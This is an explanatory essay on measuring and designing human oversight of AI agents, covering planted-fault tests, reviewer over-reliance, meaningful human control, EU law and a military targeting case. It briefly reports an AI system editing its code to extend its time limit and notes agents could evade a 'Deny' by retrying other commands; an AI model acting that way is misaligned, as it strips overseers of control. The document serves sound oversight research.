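4. Assign the items at random to four arms: a person alone, the AI alone, a person with the AI, and the AI with escalation, in which it decides the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a person.
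5. Record each decision, the assistant's verdict, and how long the reviewer had been working.
6. Compare catch rates and false alarm rates between the arms, and split both by whether the assistant was right.

The written definition helps reviewers as well as testers. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating, and they wanted a clearer idea of their role.

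The test includes harmless twins because some people raise more alarms than others. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, studied 333 airport screeners who checked cabin bags. When the system had not inserted a threat, the screeners' alarm rates ranged from 0% to 19%. Someone who raises many alarms will catch more threats without being any better at recognising them. The test system for checked luggage allowed for this by including each bag both with and without a bomb. In the billing case, the fault would be a request to give the accountant the `finance-admin` role, and its twin would be a request for `billing-viewer`.

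When a reviewer stops a planted fault, someone still has to decide whether to allow the real action it replaced. A second reviewer can decide this, so that the first doesn't find out which item was planted.

The AI-alone arm is necessary because Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI usually outperform people alone, but not the better of people alone and AI alone. It is also easy to add, since the AI can judge every item without taking up anyone's time. Reviewers should rotate through the other three arms so that one arm doesn't get all the best people, and nobody should see the same item twice.

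The table below gives invented results for 100 faults and 100 harmless twins. The assistant flagged 80 of the faults and 30 of the twins. Each cell shows how many items were stopped.

| Arm | Faults the assistant flagged (80) | Faults it missed (20) | Twins it flagged (30) | Twins it cleared (70) | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 50 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 60% | 10% |
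| AI alone | 80 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 80% | 30% |
| Person with AI | 72 | 3 | 21 | 4 | 75% | 25% |
| AI with escalation | 74 | 4 | 11 | 3 | 78% | 14% |

An organisation that looked only at the overall catch rate would not see two problems with the assistant. Reviewers stop 75 faults with its help, compared with 60 when they work alone. But they stop only 3 of the 20 faults that the assistant missed, compared with 10 when they work alone. They also stop 21 of the 30 twins that it wrongly flagged, compared with 5 when they work alone.

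### How much 100 planted faults can show

If reviewers stop 60 of 100 planted faults, their true catch rate for faults like these could be well above or below 60%. A standard way to calculate the 95% interval is Wilson's formula, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of faults and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.6 and n = 100, the interval is (0.619 ± 0.098) ÷ 1.038, or about 50% to 69%. If reviewers stopped 12 of 20 faults, the interval would run from 39% to 78%, which is too wide for most purposes. The 50% to 69% interval is somewhat too narrow if only a few reviewers judged all 100 faults.

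Comparing arms takes more faults. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 60% to 70%, an organisation needs about 350 faults in each arm. If 2% of reviewed actions are planted faults, that means 17,500 reviews per arm. The company in the staffing example, which reviews 60 actions an hour, would need more than seven working weeks for each arm. Most organisations will be able to detect only large differences.

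The choice of faults can matter more than their number. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of silent defects that people fixed ranged from 8% in one programming task to 75% in another. A test that used only faults like those in the second task would overstate how well the same reviewers fix other kinds of fault. Organisations should therefore report results for each type of fault as well as the total.

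### Rare faults and sensitivity

Half the test items in the table were faults, but in ordinary work bad actions are rare. If 20 of 10,000 actions are bad, reviewers with a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10% will stop 12 bad actions and 998 of the 9,980 good ones. About 1 stop in 84 is correct. For half of the stops to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.12%.

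The real number of needless stops would probably be lower than 998, because the twins resemble faults and most ordinary actions don't. An organisation can estimate it by checking a sample of the real actions that reviewers stopped, some of which will turn out to be faulty.

To tell whether an assistant improves judgement or just makes people more suspicious, researchers use a measure of sensitivity called d' ("d-prime"):

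d' = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z is the normal score, the point on a bell curve that has the given share of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The normal score is 0 for 50%, 0.25 for 60% and −1.28 for 10%. A reviewer who stops good and bad actions equally often has a d' of 0.

For the person alone, d' is 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53. For the person with AI, who catches 75% of bad actions with a false alarm rate of 25%, it is 0.674 − (−0.674) = 1.35. The assistant leads people to catch more bad actions but makes them worse at telling bad actions from good ones. Unaided reviewers would have caught about 81% if they had become suspicious enough to reach the same 25% false alarm rate. The AI alone has a d' of 1.37, and the AI with escalation has the highest, at 1.85.

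An organisation can be better off even when d' falls. Suppose reviewers go from stopping 60% of bad actions and 10% of good ones to stopping 75% and 25%. Among the 10,000 actions, they would stop 3 more bad actions and 1,497 more good ones. If a bad action costs $50,000 and a needless stop costs $5, the change saves $150,000 and costs about $7,500. But the organisation could have saved more by telling its unaided reviewers to be stricter.

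The d' measure assumes that how suspicious actions look follows a bell curve of the same width for good and bad actions. When it doesn't, a reviewer's d' can change just because the reviewer becomes stricter. The measure also needs plenty of data, since a gap between 1.53 and 1.35 could easily be chance with 100 faults and 100 twins in each arm. And it has no finite value if a reviewer stops all the faults or none of the twins. The usual correction replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N), so a reviewer who stopped none of 50 twins would get a false alarm rate of 1%.

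### Why people miss rare faults

People are more likely to miss something when it seldom appears. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, as described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* reports the same problem among clinicians who read mammograms. They found cancers when half the cases had one, but missed the same cancers when only 1% did.

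One leading explanation for why people miss rare targets is that they demand stronger evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rarer, people were much more inclined to answer that nothing was there (g = −1.80), but their sensitivity, or ability to tell whether a target was present, did not reliably change (g = 0.13). Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts towards answering that nothing was there, so the true average shift may be smaller.

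This habit is often sensible. If 1 action in 500 is bad, an action that looks slightly odd is probably fine. The habit becomes dangerous when missing a bad action does far more harm than stopping a good one.

Most of this research is about searching images, and permission prompts are text. But the effect also appears when people compare faces with identity documents. *You shall not pass* found that people made more errors on whichever was rarer, matching or mismatching faces, even when it made up 20% of the total.

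The effect can also distort the test. If 0.2% of actions are bad and the organisation adds planted faults at 2%, faults become about 11 times as common as usual, and reviewers will probably catch more of them. The organisation can avoid this by planting faults permanently, so that reviewers work under the same conditions whether or not they are being tested. A screening model could also help by raising the share of bad actions among those that reviewers see. If it passes 100 of 10,000 actions to a person, including 15 of the 20 bad ones, 15% of the actions that person reviews are bad.

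### What airports have learned

Airports have long tested baggage screeners by planting fake threats in their ordinary work. A system called threat image projection inserts a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or other weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat and learn at once whether it was a test. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who catch too few of the planted images.

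Threat image projection is a fairly good way to measure screeners. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million inserted images, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. During the period when the images were hard enough, about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. Decisions that affect someone's job call for a reliability of at least 0.8. Over the whole four years, reaching 0.8 took 214 images per screener on average, and reaching 0.9 took 481. By this standard, a company that spreads 100 planted faults across ten reviewers has too few to rank them fairly, though it can assess the team as a whole.

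Screeners with higher scores also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. But screeners caught 79% of those items, a lower rate than for the inserted images. The scores are therefore better for comparing screeners, or tracking them over time, than for estimating how many real threats they would catch.

There is less evidence that inserted images help people find real threats. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, they found 68.0% of the rare letters normally and 75.6% when the researchers mixed in test trials that always contained one. False alarms did not rise significantly. But in another experiment, where every test trial used the same letter, students got no better at finding the other letter.

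If agent review works the same way, planted deletions would make people better at noticing bad deletions but not false expense claims. The benefit may also be smaller at realistic test rates, because a quarter of the trials in these two experiments were tests. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each case.

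### How planted faults can mislead

Planted faults may look strange or be easier to spot than real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners to rate 600 inserted images for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022). About a third of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta and colleagues, 2025), by the same three researchers, measured how much this mattered, using the same images and 83 other screeners. It estimates that weapons lying at an odd angle were easier to find, but that without this flaw the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Leaving out simple bags lowered the detection rate much more, by about 10 percentage points. Testers of agent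 review should therefore place some faults in long, complicated sessions, where real faults are also harder to see.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted faults. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled or more familiar with the images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Paying reviewers for each planted fault they catch would give them another reason to learn what planted faults look like.

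People may also try harder when they know they are being tested. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people improved their detection overall, though they still missed more targets when targets were rare. But most testers in Anthropic's planted-command study missed the danger even though they knew they were being evaluated. Planting tests permanently should reduce the difference between how reviewers behave in tests and in ordinary work, since they can't keep up the extra effort indefinitely.

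Telling reviewers immediately whether an item was planted seems unwise. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item was associated with a stronger tendency to answer that nothing was there. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no test image. Summaries at the end of a session may avoid both problems, though the evidence on summaries comes from a single publication.

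People plant only the faults they can think of, and this is the hardest limit to overcome. To look for other faults, an organisation can have experts re-examine a random sample of approved actions, with enough time to read the action log. It can also run a covert test, in which a colleague gives an agent a realistic request that is likely to make it do something wrong. This tests whether reviewers notice the fault, find the right records and stop the agent in time.

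### Signs that a review is failing

One bad month is weak evidence. If reviewers stop 15 of 25 planted faults in one month and 11 of 25 in the next, the drop could easily be chance. When a pattern lasts, it can point to a particular change:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers stop fewer planted faults late in a session. | Fatigue | Shorten the sessions or show fewer prompts. |
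| Reviewers stop fewer of the faults that the assistant missed than they do without it. | Over-reliance | Show evidence instead of verdicts. For high-stakes actions, have reviewers decide before they see the assistant's view. |
| Catch rate and false alarm rate both rise, but d' doesn't. | The assistant makes people more suspicious without improving their judgement. | Have the assistant flag fewer actions and give a fact to check for each. |
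| Catch rate and false alarm rate both fall, but d' doesn't. | Faults have come to seem rare. | Pass on fewer, riskier actions, or plant faults more often. |
| Nearly everyone misses one kind of fault. | Reviewers lack knowledge or information. | Train them on it, add the missing fact to the briefing, or block such actions by rule. |
| Reviewers stop more than 90% of planted faults. | The faults may be too easy or too familiar. | Replace the easiest ones. |
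| Reviewers do well on planted faults but miss real ones. | The planted faults don't resemble real ones. | Make new ones from recent incidents. |
| A person with the AI does no better than the AI alone. | The person's judgement adds little. | Send people only the kinds of cases that they judge better than the AI. |

Airport screening offers a rough precedent for managing reviewer fatigue. The EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time.

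Somebody also has to collect the results and act on them. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 2016 that some airports had failed to submit results from inserted-image tests to a national database as policy required, partly because of incompatible software. The gaps limited how far the Transportation Security Administration could use the results to improve its screeners' training.

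## Judging whether the person is still in control

Planted faults show how many bad actions a review stops, but not whether the reviewer or the AI assistant is making the decisions. That may be fine if the organisation only wants fewer bad actions. But organisations often put a person in charge of approvals so that someone can be held responsible for what the agent does, and it isn't fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome they couldn't have changed.

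### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions that must hold for a person overseeing an AI system to reliably reduce its risks. The table applies them to the second hotel claim in the expense example.

| Condition | What it means | How the review could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | The reviewer can do something that prevents the harm. | The company has already paid the claim when the prompt appears. |
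| Adequate knowledge | The reviewer knows enough to see the risk and how to reduce it. | The prompt leaves out the earlier rejection. |
| Self-control | The reviewer can choose any of the options and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. | This is the reviewer's sixtieth prompt of the afternoon. |
| Fitting intentions | The reviewer wants to do the job properly. | The reviewer is the employee who will receive the money. |

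According to Sterz and colleagues, oversight is effective if and only if the reviewer has power, knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The first three are also the conditions for moral responsibility, so a reviewer who had no way to learn of the rejection would be neither effective nor to blame for the false claim.

The reviewer must have real power to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues call choices that make no difference "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A "Deny" button could become one if the agent responds to each refusal by doing the same thing with a different command. An organisation can test for this by refusing some actions and watching what the agent does next.

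The conditions don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the work. Someone overseeing a factory robot might need a stop button, while staff who use AI to assess university applications might only need to be able to disregard its recommendations. Two auditors could therefore disagree about whether the same reviewer is in control.

Requiring reviewers to justify their decisions may make them pay more attention, but if they must file a report only when they overrule the AI, they have a reason not to overrule it. Also asking them to justify a random sample of approvals would reduce that problem. Reviewers' intentions are probably the hardest to influence. Faas and colleagues, whose participants checked an AI's exam grades, accept that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions, but suggest that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

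### Control by people further away

Someone other than the reviewer might be in control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) develops an account of control for autonomous weapons and also applies it to self-driving cars. Under this account, control has two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour depends on the relevant human reasons and the facts that matter to them, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this test from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. One of their examples is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies well but was actually responding to the snow in most of the wolf photos. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The agent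 in the billing case made a similar mistake. It chose `finance-admin` because of the role's name, and would have chosen it whatever the role allowed.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. This person needn't be present when something goes wrong. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when an accident happens, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

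Tracing can fail even if nobody means any harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use. The same could easily happen between a company that sells a screening model and a customer that relies on it.

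On this account, people can control a system without approving its individual actions. That seems right, but it may let people claim control too easily. A system can meet the tracking condition by responding to the reasons of its designers or lawmakers rather than those of the person using it. A screening model that follows its developer's policy might then be under the developer's control even when it blocks something that the user has good reason to do. Anyone who describes a system as "under human control" should therefore specify whose control they mean.

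### The right to decide and effective control

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have limited control over their board of directors. Top executives may dominate the board, but they often approve whatever the company's divisions propose.

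In their model, a manager can always overrule a subordinate. Both put effort into learning which of several projects is best. A manager who learns enough picks the best one. A manager who doesn't will approve the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly could be worse. The manager's expected gain is:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − cost of the manager's effort

Here B is what the best project is worth to the manager. E is the chance that the manager learns enough to choose, and e is the same chance for the subordinate. α is the share of B that the manager can expect from the subordinate's favourite project.

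Suppose B is $1,000, E is 10%, e is 90% and α is 80%. The manager has the right to decide every case but makes the choice only 10% of the time. The subordinate effectively makes it 81% of the time (90% × 90%). In the other 9% of cases, neither knows enough and nothing happens.

The formula also shows why better subordinates get less scrutiny. Raising E by one percentage point is worth 1% × B × (1 − e × α), or $2.80. If α rises to 95%, the same increase is worth only $1.45. A sensible manager would then investigate less, and the subordinate would gain real authority without anyone changing the rules. Aghion and Tirole found that overload and urgency also increase a subordinate's real authority.

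A reviewer and an AI agent fit this model fairly well. The model applies even if the agent has no interests of its own, because α is below 100% whenever the agent makes worse choices than a fully informed reviewer would.

An assistant can increase or reduce the reviewer's real authority. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify immediately, from soft information, which can only serve as a suggestion. An assistant that shows the finance manager what `finance-admin` permits provides hard information, so the manager needs less effort to learn enough to decide. An assistant that gives only the verdict "deny" provides soft information, and if the manager simply follows it, the assistant has real authority as well as the agent.

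A reviewer's control also depends on when they get involved. Aghion and Tirole point out that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only after receiving it. A reviewer who first sees an agent's work when it is finished may similarly have little choice but to accept it.

### The argument that assisted approval is not control

Someone sceptical of assisted approval could argue as follows:

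1. The reviewer sees only what the AI selects.
2. The reviewer can't check it independently.
3. The reviewer nearly always agrees with the AI.
4. A person in that position doesn't control the outcome.
5. Therefore, assisted approval isn't control.

Mitchell and colleagues write that a person in the loop helps only if that person can "independently see into the loop".

The AI often selects which actions the reviewer sees. For example, users of auto mode get no prompt for the actions that the screening model allows. Sterz and colleagues say selection can improve a reviewer's knowledge, since people can study a few cases more carefully than thousands. But selection weakens control most when the reviewer can't see what the AI left out. A reviewer who can open the full action log and regularly examines a random sample of the omitted actions has much more control.

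A reviewer can check some questions independently but not others. The finance manager can look up the role's permissions in the cloud service without relying on the agent or the assistant. The analysts in Anthropic's farming study, who mostly adopted the agent's preferences, couldn't settle their decisions this way, because competent analysts could defend either option. Asking a second AI is a weaker check, because it may miss the same things as the first. A check that takes an hour is also of little use to a reviewer who has four minutes.

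How often a reviewer agrees with the agent shows very little by itself about whether the reviewer is still in control. Suppose two reviewers each judge 1,000 actions, of which 30 are bad, and each refuses 30. The first refuses exactly the bad ones, while the second refuses 30 at random and catches about one bad action. Both approve 97% of what the agent proposes, but only the first has any useful influence over the outcome.

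The reviewers differ in how they respond when an action is bad, which is the tracking condition applied to a person. Planted faults test this directly. By that test, the people in Anthropic's permission study had very little control, since they stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. When a reviewer has an assistant, the most informative faults are the ones the assistant misses, because catching them shows that the reviewer can depart from the assistant's advice for good reasons.

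People in charge have always relied on advisers, and defenders of assisted approval can fairly compare reviewers to them. Aghion and Tirole observe that a country's president really controls only a small number of the decisions that the executive branch makes. But a reviewer who approves everything isn't in control of those decisions, just as a minister who signs every paper unread isn't, even if the minister's advisers are human. Ministers can also question their advisers, consult a rival adviser or dismiss someone whose advice turns out badly, whereas a reviewer whose agent and assistant run on the same model may have no rival to consult.

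People can exercise control by setting limits before the agent starts. Data & Society calls this "steering", which includes choosing the agent's task, permissions and working conditions. If the company blocks all agents from granting full control of the account, nobody has to notice the problem with `finance-admin` at a prompt.

Limits keep a person in control only if the agent can't get around them. Data & Society describes tests of The AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. People also have to choose limits that restrict the agent, but most of the rules participants wrote in Yan's experiment only sent the decision back to a prompt.

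The argument is therefore convincing for a person who quickly answers prompts that give no supporting information, but weak for a reviewer who can check the facts, catches planted faults that the assistant misses, and works with an agent that can't change its own limits.

### Protection and control

There is a serious case for putting protection ahead of control. Automated checks can stop far more dangerous actions than people do, as they did in Anthropic's permission study. A user who carelessly approves a command that wipes a disk has made the decision but probably did not want the result. Blocking the command serves the user's aims better and leaves them more attention for decisions they care about. People already accept similar protection from airbags, which inflate without their approval.

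This case is strongest for actions that almost nobody would want. But protection means harm is rare, while control means the outcome depends on what a person knows and wants. A screening model that blocks an unusual but legitimate command reduces the user's control, even if it prevents a lot of harm overall. A user who understands the risks and switches off every check gains control but loses protection.

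*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how people feel about their responsibility when software limits their choices. The 274 participants monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, they had up to seven seconds to choose from six actions or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI greyed out unsafe actions and left only four, two or one. In the first nine situations, it left the correct action available.

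People with only one available action made better and faster decisions than everyone else, but felt less responsible for a crash. Cutting the choices from six to four or two did not significantly change accuracy or felt responsibility. In this experiment, the AI made people more accurate only when it left them no meaningful choice. They could still reject the one remaining action, but participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues question whether the law should require human oversight when a safe design leaves the person so little to contribute.

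The experiment also suggests that feeling responsible is a poor measure of control. In the last situation, every action led to a crash, but people who had several actions to choose from still felt more responsible than people who had one. The drone was simulated and the participants were probably not experts, so real operators might feel differently.

Conformal prediction may offer some protection while leaving people some control. As Sterz and colleagues describe it, a model proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. For certain tasks, limiting people's choices to the proposed set made decisions more accurate. People keep a real choice in doubtful cases, but the model determines which cases count as doubtful. The 95% is also an average,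 and it may not hold for cases unlike those the developers used to set up the method.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances that would make oversight unnecessary, though some people expect this to happen as developers get better at making AI do what people want. They add that developers often train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer fluent, confident answers even when these make them less sceptical. If that is right, even developers who care only about protection still need some people who can judge the AI's work independently.

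### Blame without control

A reviewer who can't prevent harm may still get the blame for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator absorbs the blame and the technology is protected, sometimes without anyone intending it.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The backup supply failed because someone had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from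 another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps.

Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish agrees that the operators made it worse. But they were acting on wrong information, in a plant where managers had ignored problems with the filters and skimped on valve testing. The operators could change the outcome, but they lacked the knowledge to use that power well.

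Something similar could happen to people who review agents. If the finance manager had clicked "Allow" at the bare prompt, the action log would show that the manager approved the change, and an investigator might look no further. The log should therefore also record what the manager saw and how long the manager had to decide. Data & Society recommends that organisations assign oversight only to people who also get the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene.

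Green (2022) argues that rules requiring human oversight can make the problem worse. Green surveyed 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and concluded that people often can't do what the policies require. The policies therefore create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for harm. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify its use and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review this justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to proceed.

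Sterz and colleagues take the criticism seriously but still support human oversight, citing studies in which people caught automated systems' errors. Their position is compatible with Green's, because Green would still allow oversight that is supported by evidence. For agents, planting faults for reviewers to find could provide some of that evidence. Private companies have no obvious equivalent of democratic approval, though they could show their results to a regulator or to customers.

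### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so the article would probably apply to an agent that screens job applicants but not to most coding agents. As far as is appropriate in the circumstances, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

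- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

The passage on automation bias describes it as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", particularly with systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, as a reviewer's assistant does. But being aware of the bias may not help much, since DeepMind's fact-checkers over-relied on the AI despite an on-screen warning. Article 26 is more demanding, because it requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

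Sterz and colleagues find that the list covers power, knowledge and self-control but barely covers intentions. It also mentions the system's output but not its input. The missing input is a serious gap for agents, because their next step often depends on something they have just read, such as the rejection of the hotel bill.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the date when Article 14 would start to apply to most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. Guides that give only the 2026 date may be out of date, so organisations should check the current consolidated text.

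The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered a case in which SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied information about a person whom a lender then refused a loan. The agency argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the law's safeguards wouldn't apply to the score that effectively settled the matter.

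In effect, the Court looked at real rather than formal authority. By the same reasoning, if an agent's proposal would seriously affect someone and the reviewer nearly always follows the assistant's verdict, a court might treat that verdict as the decision, even though a person clicked "Allow". The problem is not limited to AI, and the EU's data protection supervisor includes systems that follow predefined rules in its discussion of flawed assumptions about human oversight (EDPS, 2025).

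Several US states, including Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana, are building rules for government AI that include measures such as impact assessments and human review. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) warns that lawmakers may assume a person is exercising judgement simply because that person is present. Spatola recommends testing whether officials can still detect a system's failures after repeated use, and making sure they can override it in practice as well as on paper.

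Singapore's 2026 framework for agents is guidance rather than law, but it fits agents better than Article 14 does. Its four triggers for human approval, such as an irreversible action, apply to an agent's individual steps. In a case study of the open-source agent OpenClaw, the Singapore authority also recommends running critical safeguards, such as the off switch, separately from the agent so that the agent can't tamper with them. This would help prevent the problem Sakana AI found with its time limits.

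### A hard case: military targeting with Maven

Military targeting is an especially hard case because decisions can be urgent and mistakes can kill people. The EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that the data company Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

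The cause is in dispute. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

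A person who made the final decision had formal authority, but whether they had real authority depends on what they saw, whether they could check it, how long they had, and whether they could refuse.

We can't answer these questions from the number of strikes. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people can work at the same time, and they may have reviewed some targets days earlier. If each review took 20 minutes, 14 teams working around the clock could review a thousand targets in a day.

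Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used a very similar case to explain tracking in 2018. They imagined a soldier who relies on some method to find out whether children are present at a target. The method should report children when they are there and not when they aren't. If the intelligence about Minab was outdated, it might have looked the same whether or not there were children at the site. A careful person could then have approved the strike without knowing whether children were there. This could happen without any fault in the software, so Palantir's statement and the reports of outdated intelligence could both be true. If people instead ignored warnings, somebody may have had the right knowledge but lacked the power to stop the strike.

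Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a debate about when a person has to make a decision to stay in control of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Some scholars argue that a person must approve each attack shortly before it happens. Others think commanders can keep control by following proper procedures when they decide to deploy the weapon.

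Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't always require a last-minute decision, but they doubt that commanders currently understand such weapons well enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before deployment. The list includes whether civilians may be in the area, whether an enemy could tamper with the software and whether staff could deactivate the weapon immediately.

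The Maven case differs if a person approved each target, but that person would have needed much of the same knowledge. Elish's warning about blame also applies. If the press reports are right, an investigation that ended with the officer who approved the strike would leave out the people who supplied the outdated intelligence or ignored the warnings.
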